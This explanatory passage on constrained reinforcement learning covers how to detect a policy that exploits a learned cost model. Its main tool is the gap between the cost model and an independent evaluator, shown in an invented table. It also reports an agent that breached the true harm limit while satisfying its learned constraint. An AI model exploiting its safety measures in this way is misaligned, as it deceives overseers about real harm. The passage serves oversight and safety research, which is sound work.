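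Engineers who label only a sample of the visited states often have to stop retraining when the sample shows no new errors. If 1,000 independent labels reveal none, the error rate across the policy's visits could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or three steps in a 1,000-step episode. The assurance is weaker if the labels come from a few episodes, since neighbouring steps tend to be alike. It also covers only the current policy, and further training may take the policy to states where the error rate is higher.

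### Keeping an evaluator out of training

A separate evaluator gives a second estimate of harm. It could be a panel of experts, an additional sensor, or a model trained on different data by a different team. Its judgements must not become training labels, because the cost model would then learn to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. The two estimates would agree more closely even if the real harm had not changed.

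Engineers can partly check the cost model by comparing its predictions with each round's new labels before retraining. The model hasn't yet learned from those labels, so the comparison gives a fair estimate of its error in the states the current policy visits. But the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the labellers make every time, so the evaluator needs a different source of information.

Engineers can use the disagreement between the two as a stopping signal:

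gap = evaluator's average cost − cost model's average cost

Both averages should come from the same episodes, so that chance variation between episodes affects them equally. If the evaluator is accurate, the gap between them estimates the error term E(π). The table shows invented results for one policy at three points in training, with a budget of 25.

| Training steps | Cost model | Evaluator | Gap |
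|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 24 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 million | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 million | 24 | 34 | 10 |

The cost model's predictions have not changed, but the growing gap suggests that training is exploiting the model. Engineers should stop training this policy and label its latest behaviour. The policy at 4 million steps is unfit for use, but it is the best source of new labels because it spends the most time in the model's blind spot. The loop can end when a newly trained policy stays within budget according to the evaluator and further training no longer widens the gap.

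In the experiments with preference-based constraints, the researchers compared the learned cost with the true cost and found that the agent had exceeded the true limit while satisfying its learned constraint. They used this comparison to assess finished policies, not to decide when to stop.

The evaluator, like a safety test, becomes less reliable when it is used too often. Engineers can reduce this by checking only at a few planned points and reserving some expert judgements for a single test at the end. A small gap between the evaluator and the cost model is also weak evidence if they learned from similar data, since both may miss the same harm.
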